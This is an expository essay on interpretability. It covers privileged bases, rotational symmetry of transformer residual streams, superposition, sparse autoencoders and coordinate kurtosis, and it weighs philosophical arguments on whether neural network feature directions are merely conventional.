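# Privileged bases and rotational symmetry in neural networks, and whether features exist only relative to a basis

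## Neurons, directions and coordinate systems

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a series of long lists of numbers, the last of which gives its output. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and the point's coordinates depend on the choice of axes. A set of axes is called a basis, and a basis is privileged if something other than the choice of notation makes it special. Whether a basis is privileged matters in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's numbers how it produces its answers, because researchers have to divide each list into parts that a person can understand one at a time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Olah compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The program's memory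 is a mass of bits, and the engineer has to find where each variable starts and stops before the instructions make sense. In a network, the candidates for variables are directions in the space.

### One point on two sets of axes

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a length of 2,880 for the main vector in both models, and the lengths for the 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) range from 2,880 to 8,192. A vector with two entries is enough to show how coordinates work.

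Suppose a layer produces the vector (3, 4), which means 3 units along the first axis and 4 along the second. We can also describe it using new axes through the same origin, along the perpendicular unit vectors u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Since (3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8), the point lies 5 units along u₁ and none along u₂, so its new coordinates are (5, 0). Similarly, the point at (2, 1) has new coordinates (2, −1), though neither point has moved.

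More exactly, a basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. Both pairs of axes here are orthonormal bases, meaning that the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. To go from the old coordinates to the new ones, multiply by the matrix R whose rows are the new axes:

R = [ 0.6  0.8 ; −0.8  0.6 ]

The top row gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the bottom row gives −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. R is an orthogonal matrix, which means that its transpose Rᵀ (R with its rows and columns swapped) undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. Such matrices preserve lengths and angles. The vector has length 5 in both descriptions, and the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 in the first and 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10 in the second. Here "rotation" will mean any change of this kind between orthonormal bases,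 including mirror reflections. Leaving reflections aside, specifying a rotation takes one angle in the plane and more than four million in 2,880 dimensions.

### Layers and the residual stream

A simple layer multiplies its input by a learned weight matrix W, then applies a fixed function to each number in the result separately. The usual textbook function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output of the layer is a neuron. With ReLU, its value is the inner product of the input with one row of W, usually plus a constant (the bias), with negative values set to zero. In the neuron basis, each axis corresponds to the output of one neuron.

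The matrix step gives the same result on any set of axes, as long as the input and the weights are both written on them. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 2) computes 3 + 8 = 11 on the input (3, 4). On rotated axes where the input becomes (5, 0), the weights become (2.2, 0.4), and the result is still 11. In general, Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx) for any rotation R, so the change to the input and the matching change to the weights cancel. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its result can depend on the axes.

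Most large language models are transformers, which repeat a few kinds of layer many times. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each. The now common description of the rest of the computation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding. Each layer multiplies a copy of the stream by a matrix ("reads" it), computes something from the result, and adds its output back through another matrix ("writes" to it). At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

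Two kinds of block do the reading and writing. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token by itself and, biases aside, replaces the stream x with

x + W_out ReLU(W_in x)

The vector between the two matrices holds the block's neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. An attention block moves information between tokens through several heads. Each head projects the stream of every token it can attend to down to a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and takes a weighted average of these vectors. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. The weights depend on inner products between projections of the tokens' streams.

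Current models also normalize the stream before each block. The gpt-oss models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which for (3, 4) is about 3.54, so the block receives roughly (0.85, 1.13). Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis, reasoning that, apart from the variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The gpt-oss models also use a gated function called SwiGLU where the formula above has ReLU, and mHC, one of the designs in the experiments of *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), keeps four residual streams instead of one.

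### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a curve running through a certain patch of an image. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. Their best examples were single neurons, which are the simplest directions. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that each fire for curves at a particular angle with a radius of about 60 pixels. When they rotated an image that excited one of these neurons, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next angle began to fire. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the copy behaved much like the original.

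Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the general idea as a formula. In a linear representation, every feature i has a direction wᵢ, and when the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The strengths may be very complicated functions of the input; only the last step, from strengths to vector, is linear. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

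In the two-dimensional example, let u₁ be the direction for "is in French" and u₂ the direction for "mentions a dog". The vector (3, 4) then stands for French at strength 5 and no dog. The first neuron's value is 0.6 times the French strength minus 0.8 times the dog strength, and the second's is 0.8 times the French strength plus 0.6 times the dog strength. Each neuron therefore responds to both properties, even though the two feature directions are at right angles and the inner product with u₁ gives the French strength exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by rotating a pair of features 45° from the neuron axes. Each neuron then mixes the two features, but no information is lost, and rotating the axes back undoes the mixing.

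The definition of a feature remains unsettled. Olah objects to defining a feature as any function of the input, because "car or cat" would then count as a feature just as much as "car" does. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, though he admits that this is fuzzier. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), likewise defines features as units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Features may also have more than one direction each. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) models an activation vector as a sum of features that can each occupy a subspace of several dimensions. For most questions about axes, it is good enough to assume one direction per feature.

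### Why features and neurons came apart

*Zoom In* had already reported a neuron that doesn't correspond to a single feature. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers optimized to excite it showed whiskers, fur and shiny car bonnets separately, with no common element. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons seem to be the norm in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

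Polysemantic neurons can arise because features lie off the neuron axes, as in the French and dog example. Bereska and Gavves also mention noise during training, which may spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. A third explanation, superposition, has shaped most of the later research. It is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, no choice of axes could give each feature its own axis.

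*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The researchers trained a small network to compress five numbers (the features) into two and then recover them. It compressed them with a matrix W and recovered them with W's transpose, a bias and a ReLU. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it stored more of them. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon in the plane. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

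A smaller case from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity and ReLU matter. Three features lie in a plane with their directions 120° apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If two are present at strength 1, both are recovered at half strength. If all three are equally strong, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that from an input with none of them. These errors are infrequent when features are rare. If each feature is present independently on one input in a hundred, two or more occur together on about three inputs in ten thousand. Wider layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

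*Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Superposition also does not account for every mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy, which training of language models reduces) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for either the first or the second, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so the less interpretable neuron gives better predictions.

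### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that need not lie along the neuron axes, somebody has to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that investigators train on the activation vectors of the network they want to understand. It approximates each vector as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and the dᵢ are directions of length 1, its dictionary, usually many more than x has dimensions. An encoder (a matrix, biases and a ReLU) computes the strengths fᵢ(x). A decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the squared distance between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

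The penalty is there because an oversized dictionary can build the same vector in infinitely many ways. The three directions 120° apart add up to zero, so w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ are the same vector. The strengths sum to 1 in the first expression and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Some SAEs use a more direct rule, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the others to zero. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes SAEs with both ReLU and TopK.

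Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, training on 8 billion activation vectors. They built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, studied one of 4,096 closely, and argued that its typical direction is much easier to interpret than a neuron. They said they were agnostic about whether the network is in some deep sense composed of these features or the features are a convenient description after the fact. However, they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model.

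Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The residual stream's coordinates should therefore be arbitrary, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reported in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that in trained models they are not. One would expect individual MLP neurons to be more meaningful, because a function acts on each of them separately, yet many still mix unrelated things. A layer's state can be written in any basis, so the question is whether anything in the network, its training or its data makes some bases the right ones.

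## What makes a basis privileged

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a transformer's residual stream lacks a "privileged basis". They thought of the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, since every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. This design is unusual. Even ResNets, the most similar widely used architecture, apply nonlinear functions either to the stream itself or whenever a layer accesses it.

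If the stream's axes are arbitrary, it helps to study quantities that do not depend on them. One example is the 2021 paper's virtual weights, the product BA, where one layer writes to the stream through the matrix A and a later layer reads from it through the matrix B. Rotating the stream by a matrix R turns A into RA and B into BRᵀ, and (BRᵀ)(RA) = BA, so the virtual weights stay the same.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives a fuller definition, starting from word embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights that come next by M⁻¹, changes the coordinates completely but leaves the model's computation the same, so there is no reason to ask what a particular coordinate means. The paper calls such a basis non-privileged. Researchers can still study the space, but they have to construct the directions themselves, for instance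 by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". A basis is privileged if something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes its directions special and so might encourage features to line up with them. The paper mostly reserves "neuron" for the directions of a privileged basis.

The definition was meant to identify where it is worth looking for features on the axes, but a privileged basis does not guarantee that any are there. The paper calls privilege "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense". It lists four increasingly strict properties of a representation: it decomposes into features, the features are directions, there are no more features than dimensions, and the features lie on the axes. According to the paper, the first two properties are probably widespread, while the last two probably occur only sometimes.

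Six months later, Elhage and colleagues found extreme values on particular coordinates of the residual stream and inferred that "something in the model or its training process is breaking the symmetry". This was a problem for defining a privileged basis by architecture. "Privileged" now covers several claims that need separate tests.

### Four senses

Architectural privilege means that some operation in the network treats certain axes differently from their rotations. An operation f is equivariant under a rotation R if f(Rx) = R f(x), and architectural privilege exists where this fails. The rotation from the earlier example sends the point (2, 1) to (2, −1). ReLU leaves (2, 1) unchanged, so applying ReLU and then rotating gives (2, −1). Rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (2, 0), so ReLU is not equivariant under this rotation. The code is enough to establish this kind of privilege,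 without training the network or running it on data.

Training-induced privilege occurs when the architecture is rotationally symmetric but the training process is not. One can compare two training runs on the same data, one starting from some initial weights and the other from a rotated copy of them that computes the same function. If training doesn't depend on the axes, the second run ends at a rotated copy of the first run's final weights. Otherwise, some part of training depends on the axes, such as the optimizer or a penalty in the training objective.

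*Incidental polysemanticity* describes a small autoencoder in which a penalty privileges a basis. The network encodes its input with a matrix W and decodes it with Wᵀ, applying a ReLU only to the final output. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. However, training also penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. Rotating the activations from (3, 4) to (5, 0) reduces that sum from 7 to 5, so the penalty favours features that lie on the axes. With a strong penalty, every trained weight was 0 or close to 1 or −1. Features sometimes landed on the same axis, which made that neuron polysemantic even though each feature was aligned with an axis.

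A direction is statistically privileged if some rule picks it out from the set of activation vectors a network produces over many inputs, and the rule's choice rotates with the data. If the rule picks u for the original vectors, rotating them by R changes its choice to Ru. Picking the direction of greatest variance is one such rule. The definition doesn't depend on the coordinates used to store the activations, so a statistically privileged direction can lie at any angle to the coordinate axes.

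An analyst-relative basis stands out only given an investigator's method, settings or purpose. One can test for this by keeping the network and its inputs fixed, changing a setting such as the size of the dictionary, and checking whether the basis changes. Being definable without coordinates is not enough to make a direction privileged. For example, the direction from "woman" to "man" rotates with the embeddings, so it does not depend on coordinates, but the same is true of the direction from "teapot" to "man". In both cases, someone picked out the direction by choosing the words.

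The border between the statistical and analyst-relative senses is blurry, since somebody also has to choose the statistic.

### Hard cases

An untrained ReLU layer with random weights is a clear case of a privileged basis without features on its axes. The layer has architectural privilege, but none induced by training. Its outputs also have a form of statistical privilege, because they are never negative and so lie in the corner of the space whose edges are the neuron axes. But each neuron responds to a random mixture of its inputs, so there is no reason to expect any of the neurons to be interpretable.

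Suppose that the network and its training are symmetric under rotation, but the data contain two rare, independent features whose directions are 60° apart. Let their strengths be positive or negative, with equal variance. Most of the nonzero activation vectors then lie on two lines through the origin, at 0° and 60°. Because the architecture and training favour no axes, the only privilege is statistical. Maximising sparsity gives the lines at 0° and 60°, while maximising variance gives 30°, where the variance is three times as large as at 120°. Both results rotate with the data. Anyone who claims that a basis is statistically privileged therefore has to name the statistic. Here there is better reason to choose the sparse directions, because they generated the data, but an investigator who saw only the activations would have to assume sparsity to prefer them.

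A round Gaussian cloud has no statistical privilege. Its density depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same after any rotation. A rule that picked out a direction u from the distribution alone would also have to pick Ru for every rotation R, so it could not single out one direction. An SAE trained on such a cloud would still return a dictionary, but every rotated copy of that dictionary would have the same average reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The choice among them would come from the SAE's random starting weights and its optimizer, so the directions would be purely analyst-relative. The network could still have architectural privilege, because ReLU depends on the axes even when its input distribution is round.

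An SAE dictionary trained on real activations is harder to classify, partly because it usually has too many directions to be a basis. Strictly, then, only its directions can be privileged, individually or as a set. They are statistically privileged if the activations are sparse combinations of them and no other set of directions describes the activations equally well. They are analyst-relative to the extent that they change with the penalty or the dictionary size. An SAE's ReLU gives it architecturally privileged axes, but these are in the space of feature strengths and don't show which directions are special in the network under study.

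### Coordinate kurtosis

To detect special axes in a trained model, Elhage and colleagues first counted entries with an absolute value above 6. They wanted a measure that didn't need an arbitrary threshold, and chose the kurtosis of the entries of each activation vector, which describes how heavy-tailed they are. For a vector x with d entries that average zero, this coordinate kurtosis is

K = d × (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + … + x_d⁴) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)²

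If the entries do not average to zero, one first subtracts their mean. Fourth powers grow quickly, so a few large entries raise K a lot.

The argument for using it first assumes that the axes are arbitrary. A feature's direction then bears no relation to them, and we can treat it as random. The usual way to draw a random direction is to draw d independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This works because the joint density of the d numbers is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + … + x_d²)/2), which depends only on the vector's length, so all directions are equally likely. In many dimensions, the entries of a random direction therefore look like Gaussian draws with a typical size of 1/√d. The researchers' model had 1,280 dimensions, so a feature should typically contribute about 3% of its length to each coordinate.

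An activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength. Scaled Gaussians and sums of independent Gaussians are also Gaussian, so the entries of the whole vector should look Gaussian too. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the average fourth power is 3σ⁴, and dividing by the square of the variance gives the neutral value of 3. K varies around 3 for individual vectors, so the researchers averaged it over many tokens.

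The vector (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), for example, has all its length on one coordinate. Ignoring the correction for the mean, K = 8 × 1,296 / 36² = 8. A rotation can turn this vector into (4, −3, 2, −2, 1, −1, 1, 0), which also has length 6. The fourth powers of these entries add up to 372, so K drops to 8 × 372 / 1,296, or about 2.3. The average for a random direction is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.4 in eight dimensions and 2.995 in 1,280. In 1,280 dimensions, rotating a vector with a single nonzero entry would therefore typically reduce K from 1,280 to about 3. When the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to real residual-stream vectors, K fell from far above 3 to almost exactly 3.

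A value of K well above 3, averaged over many inputs, is good evidence that activation vectors are not randomly oriented relative to the axes, but it doesn't establish why. For a wide, untrained ReLU layer with Gaussian weights and no biases, K is about 5.4 simply because ReLU sets the negative half of a Gaussian to zero. A high value also doesn't show that the whole basis is special. If 999 entries are draws from a standard Gaussian and one more entry is 20, K is about 83, even though the other 999 axes could be arbitrary.

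A value of 3 is even less informative. Elhage and colleagues point out in a note that it could also occur if the feature strengths were themselves Gaussian. If every feature had its own axis, and the strengths on each input looked like draws from one Gaussian, K would be 3 even though the axes were fully meaningful. They doubted that this describes real models, because they expected many features to be sparse. If each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, with a Gaussian strength when active, K rises to 3/p, which is 60 for features active on 5% of inputs.

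K can also be 3 when a privileged basis exists if K is computed on axes other than the special ones. In the researchers' rotation check, the special axes were still there after the rotation, but they lay at an angle to the new coordinates, so K could not reveal them. Projection kurtosis measures how heavy-tailed the values along one fixed direction are across many inputs, so it can help to find special directions at any angle.

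### The direction of the predicted token

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, an August 2026 preprint by Nelson Guda, proposes a prediction direction that changes with the text. The model's final matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the residual stream. The prediction direction is the row for the highest-scoring token, rescaled to length 1. If the model is about to produce "Paris", the prediction direction is the rescaled row for "Paris", and it will usually be different at the next step.

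The preprint calls this direction a "content-defined privileged anchor" and describes it as a different kind of statistical privilege from that of the special coordinates Elhage and colleagues reported. The claim concerns one moving direction and doesn't identify a basis. Guda makes the same point in a post about the work, and proposes that privileged geometry should at minimum be statistically distinct from the rest of the residual stream. This is a low bar, because any cloud of activations that isn't round has some directions that meet it.

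To test the idea, Guda's preprint removes the part of each vector that lies along the prediction direction and ranks the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. In the intervention experiments, group D holds the 12 directions with the most variance, S holds the next 16, and F holds the rest, which is about 99% of the dimensions or more. In ten instruction-tuned models, scrambling D at every step of generation changed the first generated token on 64% of prompts, compared with 28% for S. Scrambling D also changed the kind of response more often (42% of outputs, compared with 9% for S), for example from continuing a story to commenting on the prompt. Scrambling a rank-matched random group had a weaker effect than scrambling either D or S.

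Vectors also cluster more tightly, relative to their overall spread, when projected onto D than onto S, and more tightly on S than on F. A control that sorted directions by variance alone, without first removing the prediction direction, reproduced on average 80% of this difference in clustering on short questions that differed mainly in wording, but only 46% on the most varied prompts.

The differences between the three groups of directions are real, but all three groups are perpendicular to the prediction direction, and it is unclear how much the differences depend on that direction. The preprint's other main observation is that the prediction direction lies 84–87° from the main axes of variance, averaged over the layers, but near-right angles are normal in high dimensions. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 87° with any given 12-dimensional subspace.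 Removing a direction that carries little variance should also hardly move the leading axes of variance, so a different starting direction might produce almost the same D and S. The variance-only control doesn't settle this, because it also grouped the directions differently.

Guda acknowledges that the preprint reports no decomposition starting from another token's row or from a random direction, and names that comparison as the direct test of whether the results depend on the model's own prediction. Every row of the final matrix rotates with the residual stream, so this property does not distinguish the predicted token's row from the others. Without the comparison, the evidence supports calling the prediction direction a useful analyst-relative reference, but whether it is statistically privileged remains open.

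## The argument that feature directions are conventional

If nothing in a network favours one set of axes for the residual stream, it is tempting to conclude that nothing fixes which direction carries which feature either. The argument has three premises:

1. Rotating the residual stream, and making the matching change to the weights, leaves the network's function unchanged.
2. Whatever differs between two such equivalent descriptions is not a real property of the network.
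3. The direction that carries a given feature differs between them.

If all three premises were true, the choice of direction would be conventional, like the choice of Greenwich for longitude zero. Premise 1 is a matter of algebra and is largely correct, but the other two are more doubtful.

### One rotation for the whole network

Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, works through the algebra for a standard transformer. In physics, a gauge freedom is a redundancy in the mathematical description, so that many settings of the variables describe the same physical situation. Van Nierop's counterpart is a rule for changing the weights that can be stated without knowing their values, can be undone, and leaves the predicted probabilities the same for every possible input.

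The derivation starts with a separate rotation for each weight matrix, then finds which choices leave the model's output unchanged. Attention scores stay the same only if the matrices that produce them rotate with the embeddings. Skip connections add each block's output to its input, so the two must use the same axes. The whole model must therefore share a single rotation. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries, which narrows the choice slightly, to rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged.

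For a stream of d dimensions, this leaves (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters, or 293,761 for the smallest GPT-2 model, where d is 768. Van Nierop counts another 1,179,648 inside the attention heads, for a total of about 1.3% of the model's parameters. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that multiplying a head's query matrix by the inverse of any invertible matrix g, and its key matrix by the transpose of g, leaves the attention scores unchanged. This freedom goes beyond rotation, which would preserve the angles between the low-dimensional vectors inside a head, so those angles are arbitrary too.

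None of these changes affects the training loss. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the general rule that if a group of transformations leaves the model's function unchanged, the expected loss is constant over all the weight settings the group connects. The data alone therefore can't favour one of these settings over another.

The comparison with gauge theory is looser than the title suggests. Gauge freedom in physics normally allows a separate choice at every point, whereas the skip connections allow only one choice for the whole residual stream. Van Nierop restores the separate choices by adding a rotation matrix to each skip connection, which adds as many parameters as degrees of freedom. One could do the same to other networks with skip connections. The argument about features requires only the single shared rotation.

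Premise 1 does not extend to the neurons in MLP blocks. Reordering the neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights, but mixing two neurons generally changes the function. By the same argument, only the neurons' numbering and scale would be conventional.

### The architecture and the trained network

Premise 1 describes a symmetry of the architecture. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) requires this in its definition of a symmetry group, which must take every setting of the weights to another setting that computes the same function. A particular network may have extra symmetries by coincidence. For example, if a neuron's output weights are all zero, changing its input weights doesn't affect the function. The paper allows for such cases by calling a symmetry group maximal if it accounts for all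 equivalent settings outside a small exceptional set.

Some symmetries also depend on data. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes a method that learns both data-independent and data-dependent transformations, and reports experiments on parts of pretrained Pythia language models. A change that preserves a network's outputs on one set of inputs may alter them on another, so it supports premise 1 less strongly than a change that preserves outputs on all inputs.

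A network with a symmetric architecture need not be symmetric after training. Ismael and van Fraassen (2003), in *Symmetry as a Guide to Superfluous Theoretical Structure*, draw the same distinction between the symmetries of a theory and those of a world it describes. Newton's law of gravitation is the same in every direction, yet a planet's elliptical orbit has a long axis.

Suppose one layer writes a feature along (1, 0) and a later layer reads along (0.6, 0.8). The inner product is 0.6, so a feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 0.6. If we apply the rotation R from the earlier examples to both vectors, the write vector becomes (0.6, −0.8), the read vector becomes (1, 0), and the product is still 0.6. But if we rotate only the write vector, the reading changes to 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. So when the later layer's weights are fixed, the reading depends on which direction carries the feature.

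Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured something similar in 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters. He rotated the vectors that attention averages across tokens by 10° towards the read-out, the directions that the final matrix uses to score the next token. Averaged over five models, this increased the prediction loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size. When he removed the averaging across tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. At 40°, where any rotation does serious damage, the ratio was 16. The symmetry in premise 1 does not apply to rotations like these, because they leave the rest of the network unrotated.

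### From symmetry to unreality

Premise 2 follows a pattern of reasoning from physics. If we add 5 miles per hour northward to the velocity of every particle in a world that obeys Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, the new world obeys the same laws, and the distances between particles are the same at every moment as in the original. The usual conclusion is that absolute velocity does not exist.

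Ismael and van Fraassen show that a transformation can preserve the laws and still change something real. Any reshuffling of the physically possible worlds preserves the laws, so if all changes that preserve the laws were unreal, there would be only one possible world. They imagine a theory whose laws allow a world of three black triangles and a world of three orange squares. Swapping the two preserves the laws, but the worlds are plainly different. On their account, a transformation suggests superfluous structure only if it preserves both the laws and everything we can directly observe.

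A crude version of premise 2, which says that two networks with the same function have the same real properties, has the same problem. A network would then share all its real properties with a lookup table that gave the same outputs, so neither its features nor their directions would be real. Anyone who holds that features are real but their directions are conventional has to count some internal differences as real and ignore others.

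Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, asks why the inference works in physics. He argues against the common answer, that absolute velocity is redundant, because if it exists, a particle's absolute velocity now helps to determine its absolute velocity later. (Similarly, the entries of a residual stream at one layer help to determine those at the next.) One can state Newton's laws without absolute velocity, but Dasgupta sees no reason why everything real should appear in the laws. His own answer is that quantities that vary under the symmetries are undetectable, and that we should do without undetectable structure. On this view, if we could detect absolute velocity, we should believe in it even if it were redundant.

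This makes networks a harder case than particles. Nobody inside a Newtonian world can detect absolute velocity, but anyone with a copy of the weights can print a vector and see that its first entry is 0.6. A defender of premise 2 could say that the investigator's tools should rotate too, just as a ship's instruments move with the ship. If we rotate a sparse autoencoder's dictionary along with the network, it works as before. But an investigator doesn't have to do this, and an unrotated dictionary would give different results.

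Further training can also reveal the difference. Ismael and van Fraassen discuss two empty buckets that look the same, though one is spinning and the other is at rest. They treat these as different situations because water in the buckets would behave differently. Similarly, two rotated copies of a network give the same outputs but can diverge if we train them further with an optimizer that treats each coordinate separately. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) use this dependence on the axes in *ARO*. Their optimizer chooses a rotated coordinate system for each update, and they report that it trains language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW, the usual optimizer.

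Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on what we count as the network. Ismael and van Fraassen accept that whether structure is superfluous depends on one's interests. For example, parts of an old sowing machine may be useless for sowing but matter to an antique collector. Someone who wants to know how a trained network computes its outputs can reasonably disregard a shared rotation, but someone studying training can't.

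Even then, symmetry alone may not settle the matter. Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, argues that when a quantity varies under symmetries, this only motivates us to avoid commitment to it. To go further, we would want an account of what the equivalent descriptions have in common. We have one for the residual stream. If two lists of vectors have all the same inner products, some rotation takes one list to the other. A table of the inner products among all the write and read vectors therefore records everything about their arrangement except the coordinates.

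In *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, Read and Møller-Nielsen criticize both Dasgupta's account and that of Ismael and van Fraassen. They also worry that approaches based on what we can know make symmetry redundant. The worry seems justified here, because defending premise 2 is mostly a matter of deciding which differences between networks to ignore, and the rotation doesn't determine which ones those are.

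### What turns with the weights

Premise 3 is ambiguous. Dasgupta notes that we can think of a symmetry passively, as a new description of the same system, or actively, as a change to the system. If rotation only redescribes the stream, the feature's direction stays the same and gets new coordinates, so premise 3 is false. If we rewrite the weights, the stored numbers for the direction change. But the rotated direction has the same role, because the same inputs cause the same layer to write along it, and the weights of the later layers that read it have rotated too.

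The main reply to the argument is that coordinates such as (1, 0) are conventional, but the relation between the write vector and the read vector is not. Similarly, Greenwich has longitude zero by convention, but its distance from Paris is a fact about the Earth.

Which relations survive depends on the group of transformations, and a larger group preserves fewer of them. Suppose we multiply the write vectors by the matrix diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate, and the read vectors by its inverse. The write vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and the read vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.8). Their dot product is still 0.6, but their lengths are now 2 and about 0.85, so the cosine of the angle between them has fallen from 0.6 to 0.6 / (2 × 0.85), or about 0.35.

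| Quantity | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Permutation of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product of a write vector and a read vector | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Number of dimensions that a set of write vectors spans | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Length of a write vector | Changes | Survives | Survives |
| Angle between two write vectors, or between a write and a read vector | Changes | Survives | Survives |
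| Size of the largest entry; coordinate kurtosis | Changes | Changes | Survives |
| Position of the largest entry in the list | Changes | Changes | Changes |

For a typical transformer, the relevant change of basis is a rotation, because normalization depends on the length of the residual stream vector, which stretching would alter. Rotations preserve angles, so when a researcher reports that two features in the residual stream are at right angles, the finding doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

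The reply does not show that any particular direction is a feature. The direction from "teapot" to "man" also rotates with the weights, so there must be some further reason to count a direction as a feature.

### Which inner product is meaningful

The last step of a language model allows more changes of basis than the rest of the stream does. If we multiply all the token vectors (the rows of the final matrix) by an invertible matrix A and the final, normalized stream vector by the inverse transpose of A, every token's score stays the same. The probabilities therefore give us no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product between two token vectors over their inner product after multiplication by A.

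Park, Choe and Veitch addressed this problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it is male or female. They call such concepts causally separable, and they define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Under some further assumptions, one choice that works is

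⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary given equal weight.

This inner product has the same value after any stretch. Suppose two separable concepts have the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the token vectors have variance 1 along both axes and no correlation. Stretching by diag(2, 1) turns the directions into (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.6, 0.6), which are about 126° apart by the ordinary Euclidean measure. But the stretch also changes C to diag(4, 1), so the causal inner product is 1.2 × (−1.6) / 4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

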